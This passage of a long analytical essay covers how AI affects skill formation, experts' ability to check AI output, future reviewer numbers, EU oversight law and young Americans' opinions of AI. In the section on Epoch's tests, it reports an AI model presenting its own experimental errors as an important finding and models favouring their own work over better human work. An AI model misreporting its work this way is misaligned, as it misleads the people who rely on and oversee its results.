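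The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. *(Im)Paired Programming* partly addresses this problem by controlling for students' previous ability. Even with that control, students who more often accepted an agent's changes automatically tended to understand their code less well than those who reviewed each file. But the control doesn't account for interest, which could also affect how carefully people review code.

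A larger set of experiments shows how much this kind of selection can matter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the second, people solved fraction problems either alone or with access to GPT-5, which could give them answers immediately. The researchers then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. The 308 people who had had access to the AI solved 71% of those problems on average, while the 277 who had worked alone solved 77%. The first trial had found a bigger gap (57% against 74%), but its exclusion rules had removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI than from the group with it.

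| Use of AI in the second trial | Share of final problems solved |
|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had access but did not use it | 89% |
| Had no access | 77% |

People who had AI but didn't use it scored 89%, compared with about 77% for people with no access, although both groups solved the problems unaided. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the groups didn't differ significantly on a pretest of three easy problems. Some of the low score among people who asked AI for answers may also be due to differences in skill or determination rather than how they used it.

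The stronger evidence comes from trials that randomly vary the kind of help people receive. Liu and colleagues describe one by Bastani and others, in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed to tutor students instead of giving them answers partly prevented the harm. An employer could run the same kind of trial by giving some recruits an assistant that explains and asks questions, and giving others one that does the work.

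### Lasting gains and delegation

AI can improve someone's work by helping them understand the problem better or by solving it for them. To find out which, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues studied 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026).

Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business in difficulty, such as a cafeteria. They had to read a short report, diagnose the problem and propose a solution. Some could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone explained the cause again and answered two multiple-choice questions without AI.

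| Effect of having had AI, in standard deviations | On the task, with AI | On the follow-up, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated participants | +1.24 | +0.17 |
| More educated participants | +0.83 | +0.07 (not significant) |

When people used AI for the task, the gap between the two education groups shrank by three-quarters. Most of the improvement disappeared when the tool was removed, but people who had used AI then did no worse than those who had not. That differs from the results of Liu and colleagues and of Shen and Tamkin. One reason may be that the follow-up concerned the same business, so people could answer it by remembering the AI's diagnosis, without being able to diagnose another company.

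The time people spent on the task also seems to matter. Among participants in Cruces and colleagues' study who asked AI for help with much of the task, those who finished quickly and those who took longer wrote equally good replies to the boss. In the follow-up, the slower group scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher. A manager couldn't have told from the replies alone which employees understood the problem.

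This comparison was exploratory, and careful people may both take longer and remember more. Cruces and colleagues say the gains carried over but don't claim that people learned a skill, because the follow-up came straight after the task and didn't include a new problem. To show a lasting gain, researchers would have to give people a new case several weeks later, again without AI. They would also need participants over 45 to find out whether older workers retain as much.

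### Trainees who lose their practice

Beginners can miss out on learning even if they never use the technology. *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes Matthew Beane's two years of observing surgeons in American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second person's help, so trainees assist throughout the operation and gradually take over more of it. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon could control the instruments alone from a console, so trainees spent much of the operation watching.

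Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot. They specialised early, which weakened their general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and found chances to operate with little supervision. These methods often went against hospital norms, and they aren't a safe model for training everyone.

Fieldwork of this kind shows how trainees lose practice, but it can't measure how common the problem is in other occupations. The robots also weren't AI, though AI can remove practice in much the same way. A senior lawyer who drafts contracts with AI no longer needs a junior to write the first version, and telling the junior not to use AI would not bring that practice back.

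AI may do less harm when trainees still do the work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI and three who learned without it. In their first 1,000 examinations after training, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught trainees to look more carefully.

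The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors. Among the six experienced doctors in Norway, detection rates before AI ranged from 12% to 37%, partly because they saw different patients. A five-point gap between two groups of three could easily be due to which doctors were in each group.

### Are younger workers more dependent?

The claim that young people depend more on AI is based largely on surveys. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain. Those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. The youngest group reported the greatest dependence on AI and had the lowest critical thinking scores.

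AI may have weakened these people's thinking, or people who prefer to delegate may have been more drawn to AI. Suppose AI has no effect on thinking. Half the population enjoys working through problems and averages 70 on a test of critical thinking, and 30% of them use AI heavily. The other half averages 50, and 70% of them use AI heavily. Heavy users would still average 56, compared with 64 for everyone else.

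The age pattern has the same weakness. Older people may score higher because they have had more years to practise, and they may use AI less for unrelated reasons. AI use would then correlate with weaker thinking even if neither affected the other. A single survey also can't show whether young people will reason differently when they are older, and self-reported dependence doesn't measure how well people work without AI.

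Experiments that measure unaided performance give little support to the idea that young or inexperienced people are especially prone to dependence. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how programmers read code, found that AI increased mental workload at every level of experience, and that participants then needed more effort to answer questions without it. Shen and Tamkin found lower quiz scores among both newer and more experienced programmers who used AI. The clearest reported decline in a skill people had already mastered was among the Polish doctors, few of whom can have been young.

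These studies are too small to rule out moderate age differences, and none was designed to compare people in their twenties with people in their fifties. Young workers may still lose more overall, because they use AI for more of their work and have learned fewer skills without it. A suitable trial would teach people of different ages the same new task, give AI to a random half of each age group, and test everyone without it a month later.

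### Which skills are worth keeping

Some losses of skill do little harm. An accountant who can no longer add long columns of figures by hand can rely on a calculator, which is always available and doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. Time spent practising arithmetic would be better spent on something else. The same argument applies to any task that AI does reliably.

In colonoscopy, AI may help enough to outweigh a loss of unaided skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI increased detection regardless of the doctor's skill. Suppose unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, but detection with AI is 36.5%, the old rate plus the average gain in trials. Patients as a whole would then be better off if doctors used AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies (6.0 ÷ 14.1).

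That result depends on how well doctors do with AI after their own skill has declined, and on which type of adenoma they miss. The Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with AI on. If lost skill explains that low rate, patients would be worse off even if the AI always stayed on. Without AI, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, as they had before AI was introduced. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a large change.

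A skill is more valuable if people need it to judge what AI produces. Shen and Tamkin argue that programmers can forget details of syntax, but need to understand concepts, read code and find errors to supervise AI. In their study, the participants who used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors. Pilots likewise need to know how to fly and navigate unaided in the rare cases when the automation fails, and they can't learn how during the emergency.

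Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. A 60-year-old lawyer who stops drafting routine contracts may lose some speed but still know what a good contract contains, while a 25-year-old may learn that by drafting them. Even if AI drafts reliably, the younger lawyer needs some of that practice or another way to learn what it teaches.

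## Studies of checking: who can oversee AI's work

Workers who learned a job before AI took over part of it are often well placed to check AI's work. In experiments, experienced people accept fewer of AI's mistakes than beginners do, although they still accept many. There is less evidence on age itself, and few studies separate age from experience.

### The last manual operators

The concern is older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer had taken over routine control while a person watched it. Many of these people had once done the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems depended on these former manual operators' skills, which later generations would not have.

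Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice at the controls. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall that knowledge easily only if they use it often. Watching a screen gives them little chance to gain the knowledge or use it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant normally. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator.

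This advantage comes from entering the occupation before automation, so younger workers won't gain it as they age. A lawyer who starts work in 2026 could reach 50 with little more practice at drafting by hand than a new recruit.

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Checking office work is easier in one respect, because a lawyer can take time to read a contract, unlike someone monitoring a chemical reaction. But someone who has just read 50 correct AI drafts may not read the next one closely.

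### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared how 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

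| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so an employer could easily miss the difference between them. If an AI system were wrong 5% of the time, these figures imply that the least experienced group would rate 77% of images correctly and the most experienced 80%. More than a third of that gap would come from the 5% of images the AI got wrong, which the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate correctly.

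The experiment had only 27 participants, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The results also don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided. Veterans may have resisted the wrong suggestions better, or they may have been better at reading difficult mammograms. To separate the two, researchers can record people's judgement before and after they see the advice, and count only the correct answers that become wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes this measure.

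*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often. It also describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. The AI's explanations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

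Newer experiments use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice containing errors scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had access to AI, so the drop measures the harm done by the errors, although the newsletter attributes it to AI use in general. The result suggests that a course in AI doesn't protect doctors from such errors.

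People can also err by ignoring good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Overruling a better model makes the result worse, so an overseer needs to know when to accept an answer as well as when to reject it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Expertise should make checking easier, which may be one reason experienced people catch more mistakes, but a senior reviewer with 40 documents to approve by the end of the day may still miss some.

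Experiments that give people wrong advice may overstate how often they accept AI's work unchecked in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the doctors do not seem to have copied what the chatbot wrote. But the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to a serious error.

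### Does age matter apart from experience?

Experience reduces reliance on wrong advice, but ageing may increase it. In *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system*, Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) gave younger and older adults a simulated medication task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The older adults trusted the aid more, were less confident in their own performance and made more mistakes by relying on it.

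This was a laboratory task, so the older participants couldn't draw on decades of professional practice, as a 58-year-old radiologist can. If age makes people worse at checking and experience makes them better, a study that compares senior with junior radiologists measures only the combined effect. Someone who changes occupation at 55 might have the disadvantages of both age and inexperience.

Young people can also be good at rejecting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks. On easy tasks, the West Point group followed the AI's wrong advice less often than the public did. Most people at West Point are cadets in their late teens or early twenties, much younger than the average adult. Training, the academy's selective admissions or a habit of taking such tasks seriously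 could explain the result.

In the same study, participants' beliefs about AI and background in it did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. That conflicts with the data-labelling experiment, where people who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer errors. Attitudes may matter more when the work is tedious than when the answer is fairly easy to see.

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a set of interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some interviewees thought that younger or less experienced colleagues would rely on AI too much. These are opinions from doctors who were still in training themselves. Interviewees also mentioned a risk unrelated to age, which is that general practitioners often have no colleague nearby to ask.

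A call centre could separate the effects of age and experience by having new recruits aged 25 and 55 judge the same cases before and after seeing AI advice, some of it wrong.

### Who does the checking in a team

AI can increase the amount of work that needs checking even when each reviewer is good at checking. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source software projects owned by Microsoft. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a trusted contributor must review it before it is added to the software.

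The early version of GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, supported five programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared projects and contributors using those languages with others using languages Copilot did not yet support. They classed the quarter of contributors who were most active before the release as "core" and the rest as "peripheral".

| Group or measure | Change after Copilot's release |
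|---|---|
| Commits by the least active peripheral contributors | +43.5% |
| Changes they proposed for review | +17.7% |
| Commits by core contributors | −19% |
| Reviews by core contributors | +6.5% |
| Follow-up corrections to proposed changes | +2.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that AI helped less experienced people contribute more code, and that experts spent more time checking that code and less time writing their own.

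Some of the change in commits may have happened without Copilot, because people who were unusually active or inactive in one year tend to return toward their usual level in the next. The comparison doesn't appear to remove this effect, because its equation has no separate trend for core contributors in the languages without Copilot. The rise in reviewing is more convincing, since people whose activity was falling back to normal should have done less of everything.

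The data end in July 2022 and don't show who used Copilot. "Core" describes a contributor's past activity, so a core contributor could be 24. More recent tools produce far more code, and some projects have struggled to keep up. Xu and colleagues note that in January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers without revealing anything useful.

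Companies could respond by having junior staff do the checking, because they often use the tools more. Companies have long asked younger employees to show senior colleagues how new software works. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes a study by Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues that examined whether this works for generative AI. In July and August 2023, the researchers interviewed 78 consultants with one or two years' experience who had just used GPT-4 to advise a fictional clothing company. They asked the consultants what problems the technology might cause between them and their managers, and how to deal with those problems.

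The consultants knew that GPT-4 made mistakes, but they mostly proposed changes to people's habits, such as training users to validate the output or having AI improve human drafts instead of writing from scratch. Experts in generative AI recommended choosing tasks where errors are tolerable and using models that link to their sources. The consultants also thought about single projects, while the experts considered what the whole company and its software suppliers could do.

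The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the juniors' suggestions were not necessarily wrong. Checking AI output is sensible advice, but it works only if the person checking can recognise a mistake. A company that relies on checking alone depends on judgement that beginners have had the least time to develop.

The interviews don't show that managers would have given better advice, because Kellogg and colleagues compared the juniors with AI experts. A manager with 20 years in consulting may know even less than the juniors about how GPT-4 fails. The interviews took place only a few months after GPT-4 came out, so consultants of the same rank in 2026 might answer differently. Good oversight seems to require knowledge of both the work and the tool, and in many teams different people have each kind. A senior and a junior employee checking a difficult case together may catch more errors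 than either would alone.

### Why AI's work still needs an expert

Checking would matter less if AI were reliable enough to work alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

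Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an earlier round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every output.

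In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader without experience of such experiments could have accepted that conclusion, since the experiment had run and the numbers were real. Noticing the mistake requires knowing that a short limit cuts answers off, which depends on experience with this kind of work rather than on age.

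Epoch is a small organisation that graded the models by its own standards, so the scores may not apply to an accounting firm or a hospital. The scores are also rising quickly. Epoch removed a chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. As AI becomes reliable at more tasks, experts will have fewer kinds of output to check, but these will include the tasks on which mistakes are hardest to see.

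### A projection of the supply of reviewers

If fewer people start in a profession, the number able to check AI's work will eventually fall. Suppose a profession has 1,000 qualified reviewers. Each year 4% of them leave and 40 people who have completed ten years' preparation replace them, so the total stays the same. Then entry permanently falls by 19%, the size of the employment gap for young Americans in exposed occupations.

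For ten years nothing changes, because everyone who qualifies in that time had already started. After that, only 32.4 people qualify each year:

reviewers next year = 0.96 × reviewers this year + 32.4

The number stops falling when 4% of it equals 32.4, which happens at 810.

| Years after entry falls | Qualified reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 965 |
| 20 | 936 |
| 30 | 894 |
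| 40 | 866 |
| Long run | 810 |

Half of the decline has happened by year 27. An employer who waited for a visible shortage before hiring more juniors would need another ten years to train them.

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumptions. The 19% gap probably overstates the fall in entry, since nearly half of that gap comes from growth in other occupations.

| Assumption | Reviewers in the long run |
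|---|---|
| Entry falls by 19% | 810 |
| Entry falls by 11% | 890 |
| Entry falls by 19% for five years, then recovers | 1,000, after a low of 965 |
| Entry falls by 19% and training takes eight years instead of ten | 810 |
| Entry falls by 19% and 3.24% leave each year instead of 4% | 1,000 |
| Entry falls by 19% and 4.5% leave each year | 720 |
| Entry falls by 19% and one in ten of those who qualify can't judge AI's work | 729 |

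Cutting two years from training would let two extra groups of trainees qualify early, but the number who qualify each year afterwards would stay at 32.4. The change would make a lasting difference only if cheaper training persuaded employers to take on more people.

Later retirement could solve the problem entirely. A fall in the leaving rate from 4% to 3.24% means the average reviewer stays for about 31 years instead of 25. But Sanzenbacher finds that older Americans in exposed jobs have become more likely to stop working, and extra departures would reduce the number of reviewers without a ten-year delay.

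The last row of the table allows for missed skill formation, which a count of job titles or licences would not reveal.

AI could also reduce the number of reviewers a profession needs. If it helped each reviewer check 23% more work, about 810 reviewers could do what 1,000 did before. A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that this is possible. AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

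Using one AI system to check another works best when the checker makes different mistakes from the people it assists. Suppose an AI checker and a human reviewer each miss 20% of errors. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they always miss the same errors. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own work.

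Growth in output could easily add more to reviewers' workload than a decline in their number, so a profession could run short of oversight capacity even if it lost no experts. If the amount of work to check grew by 2% a year, each reviewer's load after 30 years would be 81% heavier if the number of reviewers stayed at 1,000 and about 103% heavier if it fell to 894.

### What European law requires

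The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

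The Act sets no minimum experience for most overseers and doesn't require them to show that they can do the work without AI. An employer might try to meet the duty by sending a recent graduate on a course, but the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that a course alone would not be enough. Ordinary programming and contract drafting generally fall outside the high-risk categories, so much of the checking in offices will be left to employers.

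The oversight duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

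## Opinion polls and voting: is there a generational backlash?

Americans under 30 have become much more negative about AI since 2024, but there is little evidence that this has changed how they vote. Someone can dislike AI without wanting laws to restrict it, want such laws but care more about rent, or care a great deal about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons. A poll about one of these attitudes is therefore weak evidence about the others.

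### Views of AI by age

Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI's effects. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years.

| Age | Negative for society | Positive for society | Not sure about society | Negative for them personally | Not sure about themselves |
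|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 37% | 12% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% | 30% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% | 28% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 29% |

Part of the age gap arises because older people were more likely to answer "not sure". Excluding those answers, about 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected AI to be bad for society, which narrows the gap from 13 percentage points to 8. On how AI would affect them personally, the gap narrows from 9 points to about 3.

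On another question, young adults are not the most negative. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
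| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Most of the rise in concern among older people had happened by 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Young adults were the least concerned group until 2025, and have since come to share the concern that many older people already had.

Many young people must have changed their minds. People aged 23 to 29 in 2026 were already adults in 2021. If they had kept the views their age group held then, about 89% of people aged 18 to 22 would have to be more concerned than excited for the whole 18 to 29 group to reach 55%. The change therefore looks like a period effect that reached older people first. It could still become a cohort effect if people now in their twenties keep these views as they age.

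### Polls of Gen Z

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, run with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. According to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), 1,572 people responded in February and March. Gallup asked them whether AI made them feel each of five emotions.

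| Feeling | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | About the same as in 2026 | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Gen Z employees' views of AI at work also worsened, with 48% thinking the risks outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 28% placed more trust in work done with AI's help, while 69% preferred work done without it. Gallup surveyed nobody over 29, so these results show that young people's views have changed, but not that they differ from older people's.

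Other polls of young Americans focus on jobs. In the fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, 59% of people aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, and 26% of all respondents called it a major threat, according to Government Technology's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* SAN's *Americans under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions* adds that 44% expected AI to reduce opportunities and 14% expected it to increase them.

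In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 said in August 2026 that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. The share of workers who had lost jobs this way could be far smaller. If AI had replaced one worker in a hundred, and each respondent had 30 workers in mind, about 26% of respondents would know of a case. Also, few people can be sure why an employer dismissed a friend.

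### Why young adults have become more negative

Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggests in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that anger is rising because AI is worsening the prospects of entry-level workers. The fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI makes this plausible, whether or not AI caused the fall. Pew's trends also fit this explanation, since concern about AI rose most between 2024 and 2026 in the age group where expectations of job losses rose most.

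| Age | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect this, 2026 | Change | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 points | None |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 points | −9 points |

Four age groups are too few to establish a link, and anything else that turned young people against AI could have raised both figures. Adults under 30 are gloomier about society than people in their thirties and forties, but the two groups are equally likely to expect job losses, so expectations about the country's jobs can't explain the difference. Younger adults' fears about their own first jobs might explain it.

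Young people may also dislike AI because they know its faults. But adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as younger adults do (34% and 31% use one daily) and are clearly less pessimistic about society. Within Gen Z, the people who use AI most are the least angry. Non-users make up 19% of Gen Z but more than a third of those who are angry about AI.

This doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, because people who dislike it have less reason to use it. Some regular users have probably become disappointed. The share of daily users who felt excited fell by 18 percentage points in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11. Their anger hardly changed, so the growth in anger came mainly from people who use AI less often or not at all.

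Worries about creativity fit the age pattern better. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Many older people don't use chatbots, but the difference remains among those who do:

| Age | Users who think chatbots hurt their creativity | Users who think chatbots help it |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 30% | 38% |
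| 30–49 | 23% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 17% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 9% | 43% |

These percentages are approximate because they come from dividing Pew's figures for all adults by the share who use chatbots. Young users may be asking AI for help with different things, such as essays and images instead of recipes. Gottfried and colleagues found little difference between age groups on productivity and personal relationships.

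Many young people worry about AI's effect on learning, but this concern is less distinctive. Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents thought it likely that AI tools built for speed would make learning harder, including 83% of Gen Z adults and 74% of schoolchildren. But the share who expected AI to harm critical thinking barely changed from 2025 to 2026, so that fear is unlikely to explain a sudden rise in anger.

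Older people share young people's concern about AI. The Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) compared 2,008 registered voters aged 18 to 34 with registered voters of all ages. Both groups ranked misinformation and a loss of independent thinking as AI's top risks. Young voters worried far more than voters overall about AI's effect on the environment, and less about the displacement of blue-collar workers.

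Some of the hostility could reflect general pessimism. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), only 13% of young Americans thought the country was heading in the right direction. *Exit polls show young voters swinging back to Democrats* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the share had fallen to 9% by October 2026. The Bangor Daily News (2026) reports that the spring edition of the Harvard poll found deep economic anxiety and a growing belief among young people that they can't change anything.

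General pessimism can't fully explain young people's hostility to AI, because they distinguish between threats. More of them saw AI as a threat to their job prospects than said the same of outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%). Pollsters could measure how much pessimism contributes by asking people of all ages about AI, their own prospects and the state of the country, then checking whether the young are still more hostile to AI than older people who are equally pessimistic about the other two. Until someone does this, fear for their careers and worry about creativity seem the most promising explanations for the difference.

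### Support for limits and political priority

Age makes little difference to whether people want AI to slow down. In every age group in Pew's February survey, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. That must include many older people who were unsure how AI would turn out. People who want slower progress won't necessarily support a particular law, since they may not trust the government to slow AI down.

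Voters also want limits on what AI does. In the Yale poll, 84% thought humans should do all or most of the work of deciding whom to hire, and 88% thought the same about decisions on patient care. These figures are for voters of all ages.

Few people treat AI as a political priority. The Yale pollsters showed voters pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. Voters chose the cost of living in 84% of its pairings and AI in 24%. People aged 18 to 34 chose several issues, including housing, education and climate change, over 10 points more often than voters as a whole, but AI was not among these issues.

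CIRCLE's *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* (2026), from a research centre at Tufts University, reports similar results for people under 30 who voted in November. When they picked the country's top three issues, 52% included the economy and jobs, and 42% included health care. The only other issues that more than a fifth chose were the war in Iran, immigration, education and climate change. Some who chose the economy and jobs may have been thinking of AI, but the answers can't show how many.

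### Automation and earlier elections

Earlier automation seems to have changed votes. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, compared local labour markets in the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries had adopted. The Republican vote share rose more from 2012 to 2016 in the more exposed areas. By their calculation, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election.

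That calculation assumes that robots caused the change in votes, but robots spread mostly in manufacturing areas that also had other troubles. Data on whole areas also can't show whose votes changed. Retired people in a factory town might have moved towards Donald Trump as much as the workers whom robots replaced, so the study offers no evidence that one age group reacted more than another.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*. They did not rely on people's current jobs, because someone who lost factory work to a robot may now drive a van. Instead they used characteristics such as age, sex and education to estimate which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread:

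vulnerability = (sum over all occupations of the chance of holding the job × how easily robots can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country

Suppose someone would have had a 40% chance of a factory job that scores 0.9 for ease of automation, and a 60% chance of other work that scores 0.2. The part in brackets is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. People with higher vulnerability were more likely to support radical-right parties.

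The measure is based partly on age, so this is not a comparison of young and old people. It covers people who never got the job, such as a 25-year-old who would once have gone straight from school to the factory, as well as people who lost it, such as a 55-year-old who was dismissed. The average effect doesn't show whether these two groups reacted in the same way.

In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 as their industries invested in computers and software. Workers with medium or high levels of education benefited economically from digitalization, and became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support the party in government. The study mainly compared workers by education, so it doesn't show whether younger workers who benefited responded differently from older ones.

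Established workers who lose status may have a clearer grievance than entrants who were never hired. A 50-year-old translator who now corrects machine output for less pay can compare the job before and after AI, and has colleagues with the same complaint. A graduate whose applications go unanswered can't easily tell whether the cause is AI, interest rates or stronger applicants. The translator may want the old job back, while the graduate may care more about rent and student debt. Young people also vote less, so those who are discontented may abstain.

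If AI raises experienced workers' pay while closing entry-level jobs, the British findings suggest that the older workers who benefit would support the incumbent government. Young people who can't find work might turn to the opposition, creating a gap that looks generational but is caused by career stage. This is a hypothesis, since none of the three studies compared these two groups. The studies also mostly concern robots and office computers, which affected different workers from those most exposed to AI.

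### The 2026 midterms

Young Americans did vote heavily for the opposition in November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress under a Republican president. CIRCLE reports the vote for the House of Representatives by age:

| Age | Democratic | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
| 30–44 | 56% | Not given |
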